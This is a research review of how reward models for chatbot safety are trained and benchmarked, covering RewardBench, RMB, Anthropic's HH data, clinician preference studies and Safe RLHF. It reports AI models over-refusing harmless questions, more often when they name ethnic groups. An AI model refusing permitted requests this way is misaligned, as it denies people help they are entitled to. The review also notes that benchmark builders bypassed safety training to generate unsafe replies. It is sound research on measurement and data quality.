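| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0% | 87.2% | 92.2% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0% | 41.6% | 76.3% |
| UltraRM-13B | 18.0% | 94.8% | 54.3% |

The first two models do equally well on dangerous requests, but the second also scores refusals above answers for most of the harmless questions. Lambert and colleagues recommended the benchmark as a quick check of a reward model's safety behaviour, and it is a good check for this kind of fault.

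RewardBench was less useful for predicting how well a reward model would work in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after RLHF.

### One right reply among several

Newer benchmarks make the choice harder by adding more replies. For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) collected 1,021 red-teaming prompts from real conversations, covering 12 kinds of harm. GPT-4 listed what a good answer to each prompt should contain, then scored each reply on its own on a five-point scale. The researchers used these scores to pair the replies, so the comparisons came from absolute judgments of individual replies.

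They also built a "best-of-N" test, named after the practice of generating several replies and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. A reward model passes an item only if it ranks the best reply above every worse one. If it gets each comparison right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will rank the best reply above three worse ones only 51% of the time.

Scores fell accordingly. *RM-OPD* (2026), published in October, supplies more recent results for small AI judges on the same benchmark:

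| Judge | Pairs, harmlessness | Best-of-N, harmlessness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.4% | 68.2% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 51.8% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.1% | 29.9% | Zhou and colleagues |
| CompassJudger-2-7B | 80.3% | 68.2% | *RM-OPD* |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 80.4% | 66.5% | *RM-OPD* |

None of these is among today's strongest models, though judges with 7 billion parameters now match GPT-4o's results. Some of the low scores also reflect chatbots' own safety training, which sometimes led them to give a neutral answer instead of judging harmful material.

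Zhou and colleagues found that the best judges did well on non-violent crime and specialised advice but poorly on privacy and intellectual property. When three people judged a sample of pairs from each benchmark, they agreed with RMB's harmlessness labels 78.0% of the time and with RewardBench's 89.1%. RewardBench mostly pairs a refusal with a harmful reply, while RMB also includes pairs of harmless replies in which one is better, and those are harder to judge.

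*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) moved to four replies per prompt, only one of them right, which lowers the expected score for random guessing to 25%. The safety section has 450 prompts. In one example, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The right reply refuses and warns of infection and scarring, while the three wrong ones give instructions.

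Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one, but safety scores did not cause the drop. The highest safety score that Malik and colleagues report is 96.9%, from a reward model that scored 37.5% on following precise instructions. Safety scores may be high partly because of how the researchers built that part of the benchmark. Recent chatbots mostly refused when they should, so the researchers got wrong replies from weak or deliberately unsafe models, or by using instructions that bypassed a model's safety training. Such replies may be easy to recognise. The researchers also left out several kinds of request on which people disagree about what a model should do. And since they describe each item as one refusal and three replies that comply, a reward model that favoured all refusals should do well. Such a model would have scored badly on the 250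 harmless questions in the first RewardBench, where refusing was the wrong reply.

A few of the labels are wrong too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six safety items, including a request for a *Game of Thrones* script where the benchmark counts a refusal on copyright grounds as correct and a short piece of fan fiction as wrong. Six is a small share of the 450 items, but a reward model that scores 96.9% misses only about 14, so wrong labels could account for much of its measured error.

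### What a high score establishes

A reward model with 97% accuracy nearly always picks the right reply among those in the test. This matters because a chatbot trained with a reward model that preferred the tattoo-gun instructions would learn to write them. But the test compares only replies to the same prompt. A reward model could be perfect on it and still score the tattoo-gun instructions above a sound refusal to explain how to make a bomb, in which case no cut-off score would separate safe replies from unsafe ones.

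Malik and colleagues included a test that comes closer to checking for such a line. Questions in the part called Ties, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers. To do well, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups must be larger than the differences among the right answers. A similar test for safety would require every acceptable reply to score above every unacceptable one, but the benchmark's Ties questions cover only general knowledge.

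Whether a high score leads to a better chatbot depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 replies on seven sets of tasks. The models' average results correlated strongly with their RewardBench 2 scores (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The tasks covered mathematics, coding, factual questions and general instructions, but none measured harm.

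The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same chatbot, which averaged 54.1 on their tests beforehand, with 17 reward models. One with a benchmark score of 72.9 raised the chatbot's average only to 54.5, while another that scored 49.8 raised it to 60.2. The high-scoring reward model was built from a different language model than the chatbot, and this mismatch mattered more than accuracy. The researchers concluded that a good benchmark score is necessary for strong RLHF training but "not sufficient".

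Zhou and colleagues looked at harm directly by using reward models to pick the best of five replies and testing the results on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and on helpfulness benchmarks. RMB's rankings of the reward models matched the outcomes better than RewardBench's did, and best-of-N rankings generally matched them better than rankings from pairs. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning, which they considered too slow and unstable.

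### Comparisons in 2026

Researchers still use all these benchmarks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) lists RewardBench 2 and RMB among its tests. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) uses the original RewardBench and RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect small errors and avoid being swayed by polished style. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page lists results for 188 models on RewardBench 2 and does not classify the benchmark as a whole as saturated, though scores on the safety part already had little room to improve in 2025.

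Researchers also still train reward models on the HH dataset, more than four years after Anthropic's workers made the judgments in it about an early chatbot. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) trained 54 reward models on it, citing its popularity and its separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model trained only on pairs, 9,371 of which are safety comparisons derived from HH.

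In other recent work, the pairs no longer come from anyone choosing between two replies. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) uses pairs ordered by how serious a violation is under a written guideline. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, compares its method with several others, including direct preference optimization. To create training pairs for direct preference optimization, the researchers generated 12 replies to each prompt and scored each reply separately against a rubric.

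## Is the preferred reply a harmless one?

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two replies' scores, so adding the same number to both does not change its predictions. That number can differ from prompt to prompt. Comparisons between replies to the same prompt therefore cannot determine the score at which a reply becomes safe, no matter how many a developer collects.

Take the user with a wasp nest under the roof, and suppose that both replies recommend burning it with petrol. Reply A stops there, while reply B adds that the user should keep a bucket of water nearby. If 88% of judges prefer B, the reward model should score it 2 points above A. Many pairs of scores would do:

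| Score of A | Score of B | Predicted share choosing B | Replies scoring above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 88% | Both |
| −1 | 1 | 88% | B only |
| −3 | −1 | 88% | Neither |

The training penalty is the same in every row, so the comparison favours none of them. The dataset records B as "chosen", which here means only "less bad". Two sensible replies that both recommend a pest controller, one slightly clearer than the other, could produce an identical record. Adding a third reply to the petrol pair would not solve the problem, because even if judges preferred it to the other two, it might still be unsafe.

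Rafailov and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), prove that the added number makes no difference to the ideal result of RLHF either. With the usual penalty for drift, the best possible trained model gives each reply a probability proportional to:

P(reply under the starting model) × e^(score / β)

Adding c to every score multiplies all these values by e^(c/β), and the factor cancels when the values are scaled into probabilities that sum to 1. Suppose the starting model writes only A and B, equally often. If B scores 2 points higher than A and β = 0.1, the trained model is e^20 (nearly 500 million) times as likely to write B as A. It would recommend petrol and a bucket of water practically every time, whichever row of scores the reward model had learned.

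The same proof can be read as a defence of comparisons. A developer who only wants a model to give its best reply needs no zero point, and a chatbot can nearly always refuse or suggest something safer. If the starting model sometimes gives such a reply and the reward model ranks it first, training will favour it. The lack of a zero point matters when all the available replies are bad, or when the developer wants to block any reply that scores below a cut-off. For blocking replies this way, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step to turn reward scores into meaningful probabilities.

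Psychologists knew of this problem long before chatbots. In *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*, Böckenholt (2004) pointed out that ranking one item above another does not show whether either is attractive. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* describes one way around this. The researchers used comparative judgments to place stimuli such as pictures on a scale, then found the scale's zero point using separate ratings that started at "the picture evokes no pleasure".

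### What counted as harmless in the HH dataset

How much this matters depends on how often the better reply is still harmful. In the red-teaming half of the HH dataset, workers picked the more harmful of two replies, and the published data label the other one "chosen", whether or not anyone approved of it.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, checked what these chosen replies contained. They first read 400 conversations to work out a set of categories, then sorted a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 chosen conversations by hand, about 4,200 in all:

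| Category | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | The model refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | The model does no harm because it fails to perform: it writes nonsense, repeats the question, does not understand or asks for more information | 44.5% |
| Harmful | The model answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions about a minority group | 43.7% |

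In one conversation from the dataset, a user posing as a detective asks whom to frame for a murder, then proposes a homeless man who is in jail and has no alibi. The reply recorded as harmless expresses some doubt and asks whether the user has any homeless friends to choose from instead. The reply recorded as harmful suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. A worker could reasonably judge the second reply worse, but a model trained on this pair learns to prefer the first.

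Chehbouni and colleagues conclude that in about 43% of cases the workers had no harmless reply to choose. That is probably close to the truth, but the researchers labelled only the chosen replies, and a worker could also have chosen a harmful reply by misjudging which of the two was worse. Meta's annotators labelled both replies and found both unsafe in about a third of pairs, which is firmer evidence.

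The categories were also a matter of judgment. The researchers labelled the conversations themselves, one person to each. When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, the category totals stayed close, but agreement on individual conversations was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50. One researcher called a reply harmful and another called it acceptable when it said that Black Lives Matter should pursue its goals with more careful thinking and less confrontation.

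The definition of "acceptable" was strict too. Some workers had asked harmless questions, such as whether time flows only forward or what the model would write while eating alphabet soup. An ordinary good answer to these doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories, and asking for more information is sometimes sensible, so the 11.8% is probably too low. If every chosen reply that wasn't harmful counts as acceptable, the figure is 56.3%.

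Two checks suggest that strict labelling does not fully explain the high share of harmful replies. The researchers applied the same categories to a small set of harmlessness examples in BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models, and found 62% acceptable and 12% harmful. They also looked at BeaverTails, a later dataset whose annotators judged safety separately from preference and labelled 45% of the preferred replies harmful.

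In *SEAL* (2025), Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each reply in 160,800 pairs from the HH dataset as helpful or not and harmless or not. In 73% of pairs, these labels did not favor either reply. The figure covers both halves of the dataset and does not separate two good replies from two bad ones. Other language models sometimes label the replies differently, the researchers caution, but they read pairs themselves and confirmed that the two replies were often hard to tell apart.

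They also examined a public reward model before and after its developers added the HH data to its training. Afterwards, it still scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of pairs. But among replies to the same prompt, after allowing for other traits such as eloquence, harmless ones went from scoring 0.85 points lower than harmful ones to scoring 2.09 points higher. The comparisons taught the reward model something about harm, even though many of the individual choices were poor.

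### What models learn from those choices

Chehbouni and colleagues tested what language models learn from the HH dataset alone by training three models on it with direct preference optimization. They picked small, older models without extensive safety training, so that any refusals would come from the HH data. They trained each model on three versions of the data: the helpfulness comparisons alone, the full dataset, and a filtered version that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

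The researchers then tried the models on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that a cautious model might mistake for unsafe. They generated 25 replies to each prompt:

| Model | Training data | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
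| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Training on the full dataset did make the models safer. They refused about half of the unsafe prompts, while the models trained only for helpfulness refused almost none. On a separate test with toxic opening lines, the chance that GPT-2 produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts fell from 54% to 16%.

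Some of these refusals were closer to confusion. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia produced an apology, a statement that it did not understand the question and a request to rephrase it. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a reply like this could count as one. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's replies after training on the full dataset and in 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone, as one would expect if 44.5% of the chosen replies had been preferred because they failed to do what was asked. A confused reply to a request for burglary tips is less harmful than one that supplies them, and the comparison does not distinguish confusion from a considered refusal.

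The models also refused questions about some demographic groups more often than others. The researchers took 25 safe and 25 unsafe XSTest prompts about demographic groups and inserted each of the 50 identity terms into each prompt, for 2,500 prompts in total. GPT-2, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of the safe questions that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people. It refused 20% of the same questions when the term was "older" and 30% when it was "young".

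A likely cause is that some groups came up mostly in attacks. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-teaming half of the dataset, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness half. A model could learn to treat a group's name as a sign of danger. Removing prompts with identity terms lowered refusals of safe questions for almost every term, which supports this explanation. But it also lowered refusals of unsafe prompts in all three models, and it did not reduce Pythia's overall refusals of safe XSTest prompts. Larger chatbots trained on many other kinds of data may not behave the same way.

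Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 influential papers that cite Bai and colleagues, leaving out four that they could not access or that barely mentioned the work. Fewer than half were about safety. Only 16 used the dataset, and half of those used it to test optimisation methods without any safety aim. About half of the surveyed papers mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, which researchers often treat as an unavoidable drawback of safety.

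Chehbouni and colleagues object that much of this loss comes from oversimplified goals and poor data. The two aims do conflict when a model is asked how to kill someone, but refusing a harmless question because it names an ethnic group makes nobody safer. Their results fit this argument, but they did not test it directly by training the same models on pairs in which the chosen reply was always acceptable.

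### When clinicians compare and rate the same replies

Experts with a written scale might judge harm better than the HH workers did, and a recent medical study allows a check. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 700 clinicians from over 28 countries. The clinicians picked the better of two answers to a medical question without knowing which models had written them. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 means an answer has notable problems and could mislead, and −2 means it is dangerous or seriously misleading. The researchers counted both scores as failures.

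They used the comparisons to rank the models with the Bradley–Terry formula. Here are the top four and bottom two of the 12 models with published results:

| Model | Preference rank | Preference score | Harmlessness failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.82 | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 0.73 | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3 | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 0.33 | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | −0.53 | 6.8% |
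| GPT-4o | 12 | −0.70 | 15.7% |

The most preferred of the 12 models failed on harmlessness most often, and the third most preferred failed least often. Across all 12, the correlation between preference scores and failure rates is about −0.06, so the preference ranking would have given someone choosing a medical chatbot almost no information about how often its answers failed. (The study also reports a correlation of −0.61, which does not match its published failure rates.)

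But the models were not given the same cases. Different specialties chose models that suited their work, and some models had to interpret images as well as text. A model with harder cases could fail more often without being less safe. Elhassan and colleagues therefore warn against using the failure rates to rank how dangerous the models are.

Individual choices offer a fairer test, since both answers in a pair respond to the same case. In 5,162 comparisons, the clinician who made the choice also rated both answers for harmlessness. The preferred answer had the higher rating in 54.0% of these comparisons, the same rating in 42.0%, and the lower rating in only 4.0%. The researchers emphasise that the preferred answer scored no higher than the other in 46.0% of comparisons, but most of those were ties. When the ratings differed, clinicians preferred the answer they rated more harmless 93% of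 the time (54.0 / 58.0). For accuracy, the figure was 97%.

These figures may somewhat overstate how well preference indicates safety, because a clinician who has just preferred an answer may also rate it more generously. But they are still hard to reconcile with the study's claim that preference is a poor proxy for safety, at least within a single pair.

The study's other main argument is that presentation influenced the clinicians slightly more than safety did. The length, clarity and completeness of the two answers predicted the clinicians' choices better than accuracy and harmlessness did, scoring 0.588 against 0.551 on a measure of fit where higher is better. All the features together scored only 0.731, so the two groups of features overlap heavily. Counting completeness as presentation is also doubtful in medicine, where leaving out a warning sign can be dangerous.

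Ties help explain why we can learn little about safety from the ranking even though clinicians usually pick the safer answer. When two answers are equally harmless or equally harmful, clinicians must choose between them on other grounds. The winner gets the same credit in the ranking whether both answers scored +2 or both scored −2.

Elhassan and colleagues do not report how many of the ties were between two failing answers, which is the most important number for judging comparisons. They do report that an answer that fails on one criterion tends to score poorly on others, but that finding is about single answers rather than pairs. Their results for separate specialties allow a partial estimate. In questions about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), 86.9% of answers failed on accuracy and 13.1% did not. If clinicians compared these answers with one another,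 and each answer appeared equally often, at most 26.2% of the pairs could have contained an answer that did not fail, and in at least 73.8% the clinician was choosing between two inaccurate readings.

On harmlessness, 24.4% of answers in the same specialty failed, so the share of pairs with two harmful answers could be anywhere from zero to 24.4%. Both answers in a pair probably fail more often than chance would suggest, because some cases are harder than others. Across all specialties, answers failed on harmlessness more often for long case descriptions (37%) than for short ones (22%).

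Elhassan and colleagues propose a corrected ranking. Whenever a clinician preferred one answer but rated the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, they reversed the result and recalculated the scores. This moved several models up or down. But reversing a choice between two dangerous answers only changes which dangerous answer wins, so the corrected ranking, like the original, can't show that both were dangerous. The ratings can show this, since a clinician can give both answers −2.

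### Letting judges reject both replies

A small change to the comparison would record shared failures directly. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) add a third option, rejecting both replies, and give it a fixed score of zero. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes:

P(rejecting both) = 1 / (1 + e^(score A) + e^(score B))

The chance of choosing A is e^(score A) divided by the same total, and likewise for B. Adding a constant to both scores now changes the predictions. Under the three sets of scores for the petrol replies, 4%, 24% and 71% of judges would reject both, but in each case 88% of those who chose a reply would still pick B. A developer who saw 71% of judges reject the pair would know which row was right. A score above zero now means judges would choose the reply over rejection more often than not.

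Rho and Lee tested the idea on film reviews. A small language model continued the openings of reviews, and positive continuations counted as acceptable. A second program compared continuations in pairs, picking one or rejecting both, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. They then used the reward model to pick the best continuation for each of 1,000 new openings and counted how often it approved a winner that was unacceptable. This happened 104 times with one continuation per opening and 210 times with 32, even though average quality improved. With more candidates, the reward model is more likely to badly overrate one of the poor ones.

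Generating the continuations in two batches of 16 and raising the score required for approval cut the errors from 210 to 63, with only a small loss of average quality. This shows the method can work under favourable conditions. The simulated judge chose by the same formula that the reward model assumed, which real people would not follow exactly, and the task had nothing to do with harm. Real judges would also need to know what to reject. If they are asked only whether a reply is good enough, some will accept a useful but dangerous answer, and others will reject a safe one for being dull.

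Some datasets already collect this information. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators could mark neither reply as valid, but the researchers removed those pairs before training, as Rho and Lee note. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing anonymous models, can also mark both answers as bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that about 17% were "both are bad". The votes concern general quality, so they do not show how many of those answers were harmful.

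Chen and colleagues also found a drawback to absolute verdicts. Voters became steadily harsher about pairs of models that had not changed. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. Individual voters became stricter over time, and newcomers in 2024 were stricter from their first vote than people who had joined in 2023. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

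If judgments of harm drift in the same way, the same reply could be judged safe one year and unsafe the next. Chen and colleagues suggest having people keep judging some unchanged pairs of models and using the shift in those judgments to correct the rest. In their data, this correction cut the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 percentage points to 0.19.

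## Can a separate safety label supply the missing line?

Comparisons only rank replies, so several research groups have also collected an absolute judgment of each reply, which can mark where harm begins. Meta added a safety label to its reward model's training for this reason, and other teams have given such labels a larger role.

### One rule at a time

DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) describes Sparrow, a research chatbot that could search the internet for evidence. Participants saw several answers to the same question and chose the one they liked most, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices. The researchers also wrote a short list of rules, such as not making threatening statements and not claiming to be a person. Participants then tried to trick Sparrow into breaking the rules, and raters judged separately whether it had broken each one.

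The rule model, a second model trained on these judgments, estimated whether Sparrow had broken a given rule. Unlike an HH worker's choice of the "more harmful" reply, a judgment about one named rule has a definite meaning, and raters can judge that every reply to a prompt breaks the rule.

Reinforcement learning used both models. Afterwards, participants could still trick Sparrow into breaking a rule 8% of the time, while DeepMind's original dialogue model broke the rules about three times as often. Sparrow differed from that model in several ways, so the rule judgments may account for only part of the improvement. DeepMind called the rules preliminary and wanted experts and affected groups to help write better ones.

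Sparrow's training added the two models' scores together, so a reply that people like very much can still score well even if it probably contains a violation. Researchers at Peking University tried to prevent this by setting a limit on harm.

### Two judgments of every reply

To build the *BeaverTails* dataset, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took opening questions from Anthropic's red-teaming study and generated several replies to each with Alpaca-7B. In the first of two stages, about 70 annotators checked each reply against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violations, self-harm and controversial political topics. A reply counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Annotators judged it together with the question, so a reply that steered a dangerous request towards something constructive could count as safe.

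In the second stage, annotators ranked the replies to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Detailed instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness. Every safe reply had to rank above every unsafe one for harmlessness. The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 different question-and-answer pairs, and about 55% of the labels are "unsafe". It also has 361,903 comparisons for each of the two qualities.

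BeaverTails annotators agreed on the safety label 81.7% of the time but on which reply was more harmless only 60.9% of the time. If chance agreement is about 50% for both tasks, these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.63 and 0.22. This pattern is the reverse of the result for Chinese paintings, but it fits Anthropic's red-teaming study, in which people agreed more on whether an attack had succeeded than on how well. Many BeaverTails pairs probably contained two safe or two unsafe replies that differed little in harmlessness. The ranking rule should have made it easy to agree on pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply, so agreement on the other pairs was probably even lower than 60.9%.

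### A cost model with a zero

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, turned the two kinds of judgment into training signals. They trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness data. A higher cost means a more harmful reply, and zero is the line between safe and unsafe. For each pair, the cost model's penalty has three parts:

penalty = log(1 + e^(C_less − C_more)) + log(1 + e^(−s_more × C_more)) + log(1 + e^(−s_less × C_less))

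C_more is the cost of the reply that annotators ranked as more harmful, and C_less is the cost of the other. The number s is +1 for a reply labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty. Each of the other parts concerns a single reply, and shrinks as a harmful reply's cost rises above zero or a harmless reply's cost falls below zero.

Take the two petrol replies to the wasp-nest question again, where A is the more harmful because it leaves out the bucket of water. The ranking alone could not choose between three sets of scores, but the labels can:

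| Cost of A | Cost of B | Penalty from ranking alone | Total if both labelled unsafe | Total if only A labelled unsafe | Total if both labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 1.49 | 4.49 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.13 | 4.49 | 1.49 | 0.49 |

Annotators should label both replies unsafe, which gives the first row by far the lowest penalty of the three. B is still better than A, but B's cost is now above zero.

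Dai and colleagues point out that the label terms are comparisons too. They imagine a reply exactly on the boundary, with a cost of zero. Labelling a real reply "harmful" amounts to ranking it as worse than the imaginary one. Rho and Lee's option of rejecting both replies sets a zero point in a similar way, but the safety label concerns only harm.

The cost model was better at separating safe replies from unsafe ones than at ranking pairs of replies. In the first round of training, it put 95.6% of test replies on the correct side of zero and ranked 74.5% of pairs correctly. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds scored 85.8% and 70.4%, so it misclassified about one reply in seven, even by the annotators' own labels.

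### Raising the price of harm

Dai and colleagues wanted the language model to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost of every reply at or below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that for every possible reply, so they settled for an average:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ limit

The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. To enforce it, they used a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as an adjustable price on harm. Leaving aside the penalty for drift, the language model trains to maximise reward − λ × cost, and λ changes as training goes on:

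new λ = λ × e^(α × λ × (average cost − limit))

The number α controls how fast λ changes. If the average cost is above the limit, the exponent is positive and λ rises. If it is below the limit, λ falls, and training can put more weight on helpfulness.

Suppose, with invented scores, that the model has only two replies to the wasp question. The petrol reply has a reward of 5 and a cost of 1, and the pest-control reply has a reward of 2 and a cost of −4. The model recommends petrol 60% of the time, so the average cost is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−4) = −1, which is 2 above the limit of −3. With the researchers' settings for the second round (a starting λ of 0.5 and an α of 0.04), λ develops as follows if the average cost stays at −1:

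| Updates | λ | Value of petrol reply | Value of pest-control reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 4.48 | 4.08 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 4.38 | 4.49 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 4.18 | 5.28 |

By the fifth update, pest control is the more valuable reply, and training starts to favour it. If the share of petrol replies then drops to 10%, the average cost is −3.5, below the limit, so λ begins to fall.

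### What three rounds achieved

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, which had little safety training, and ran the procedure three times. Each round used new replies from the latest model, and from the second round on, the researchers also wrote new attacks on it. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's replies to the test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's.

Human judges also compared the models' replies, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings. The final model scored 238 points higher than Alpaca-7B for harmlessness and 364 points higher for helpfulness. On the usual Elo scale, those leads correspond to winning about 80% and 89% of comparisons.

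To test whether the moving λ helped, the researchers trained other models with a fixed weight on cost, using seven values from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4.

Ji and colleagues asked whether the comparisons were still necessary once there were safety labels. They trained versions of Alpaca-7B in several ways and had GPT-4 compare each with the original:

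| Training signal | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF: separate comparisons and safety labels | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Classifiers for the 14 harms, highest probability used as cost | 74.0% | 64.5% |
| Classifiers for the 14 harms, average probability used as cost | 69.4% | 59.1% |
| One comparison covering both qualities | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| HH dataset | 64.9% | 66.2% |

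The two systems that used only labels to measure harm did worse on harmlessness than those trained only on comparisons. Averaging 14 classifiers is a poor way to measure harm, since a reply that is certainly dangerous in one category and harmless in the others would have a cost of just 0.07. But Dai and colleagues also used a safety classifier's raw score as the cost, and this too improved harmlessness much less than the full cost model did. They argue that comparisons give training a direction, while labels help it balance safety against helpfulness.

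Annotators also agreed more often when they judged the two qualities separately. They agreed 61.7% of the time when they had to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness in a single choice, compared with 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on harmlessness when they judged each separately.

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, repeated the test on a follow-up dataset of 265,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs, which also grades unsafe replies at three levels of severity. They trained three generations of Alpaca models on either combined or separate preferences, then compared each with its untrained version. Switching from combined to separate preferences raised the harmlessness win rate from 86.1% to 86.5% for the oldest generation, from 88.6% to 94.0% for the next, and from 86.8% to 92.5% for the newest. Helpfulness also improved each time. They used ordinary RLHF for the combined preferences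 and Safe RLHF for the separate ones, so the gains could come from either the data or the training method.

### What an average allows

In the wasp example, a model that recommends petrol 20% of the time has an average cost of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−4) = −3, which just meets the limit of −3. With a limit of 0, it could recommend petrol 80% of the time. Very safe replies offset unsafe ones in the average, but a harmless answer to one user does not protect another who is told to use petrol.

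*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation" and proposes counting any cost below zero as zero. The pest-control reply then contributes nothing to the average, and a model that recommends petrol 20% of the time has an average cost of 0.2. The average can reach zero only if no reply has a cost above zero, which restores the limit that Dai and colleagues originally wanted. In the paper's experiments, Safe RLHF was less safe than the new method. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs to account for rare disasters.

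A stricter limit on the average does leave less room for unsafe replies, and Dai and colleagues' final model produced few of them. But a limit of −3 does not set the share of harmful replies, because that share depends on how far below zero the safe replies lie, which the labels do not determine. A developer has to measure the share directly, as Dai and colleagues did.

### Whose line is it?

A cost model's zero depends on what its annotators judged harmful. Dai and colleagues' data partner tested about 200 candidate annotators and kept the 70 who matched the research team's answers at least 90% of the time. The researchers then checked at least a tenth of each batch and required 90% agreement before accepting it. This probably made the labels more consistent, but it also built the researchers' view of harm into them. The researchers did not aim for complete agreement, partly because they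 feared adding more of their own biases.

BeaverTails acknowledges that its annotators had similar cultural backgrounds and that this may have narrowed the preferences in the data. It also says its 14 categories overlap and may miss some harms. A developer can at least read the list of categories and change it.

A yes-or-no label also discards the degree of harm, as Google's labels did. The ranking term can separate two unsafe replies to the same prompt, but a mild insult and a working bomb recipe usually answer different prompts, and the annotators did not compare replies across prompts. Counting harm categories does not solve this, because Ji and colleagues found that a reply flagged in several categories was not necessarily more harmful than one flagged in a single one.

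### Later versions

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and a language model, which takes a lot of memory and computing power. SafeDPO, which *BSO* (2026) describes, applies the safety labels directly to the training pairs for direct preference optimization. If the preferred reply is unsafe and the other is safe, it swaps them, so the safe reply becomes the preferred one. It also adds a margin to pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply. *BSO* calls this margin a heuristic because it does not follow from the training objective.

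*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) changes how the cost is learned. Its method had a harmlessness win rate of 82.1%, against 76.5% for Safe RLHF, and a helpfulness win rate of 80.7%, against 79.4%. Average cost barely changed, from −2.97 to −3.03, which again suggests that the average is a poor summary of how harmless a model's replies are. A model trained only for reward, with no cost model, still won 60.7% of harmlessness comparisons against its starting point, so helpfulness and harmlessness conflict less than the constrained objective might suggest.

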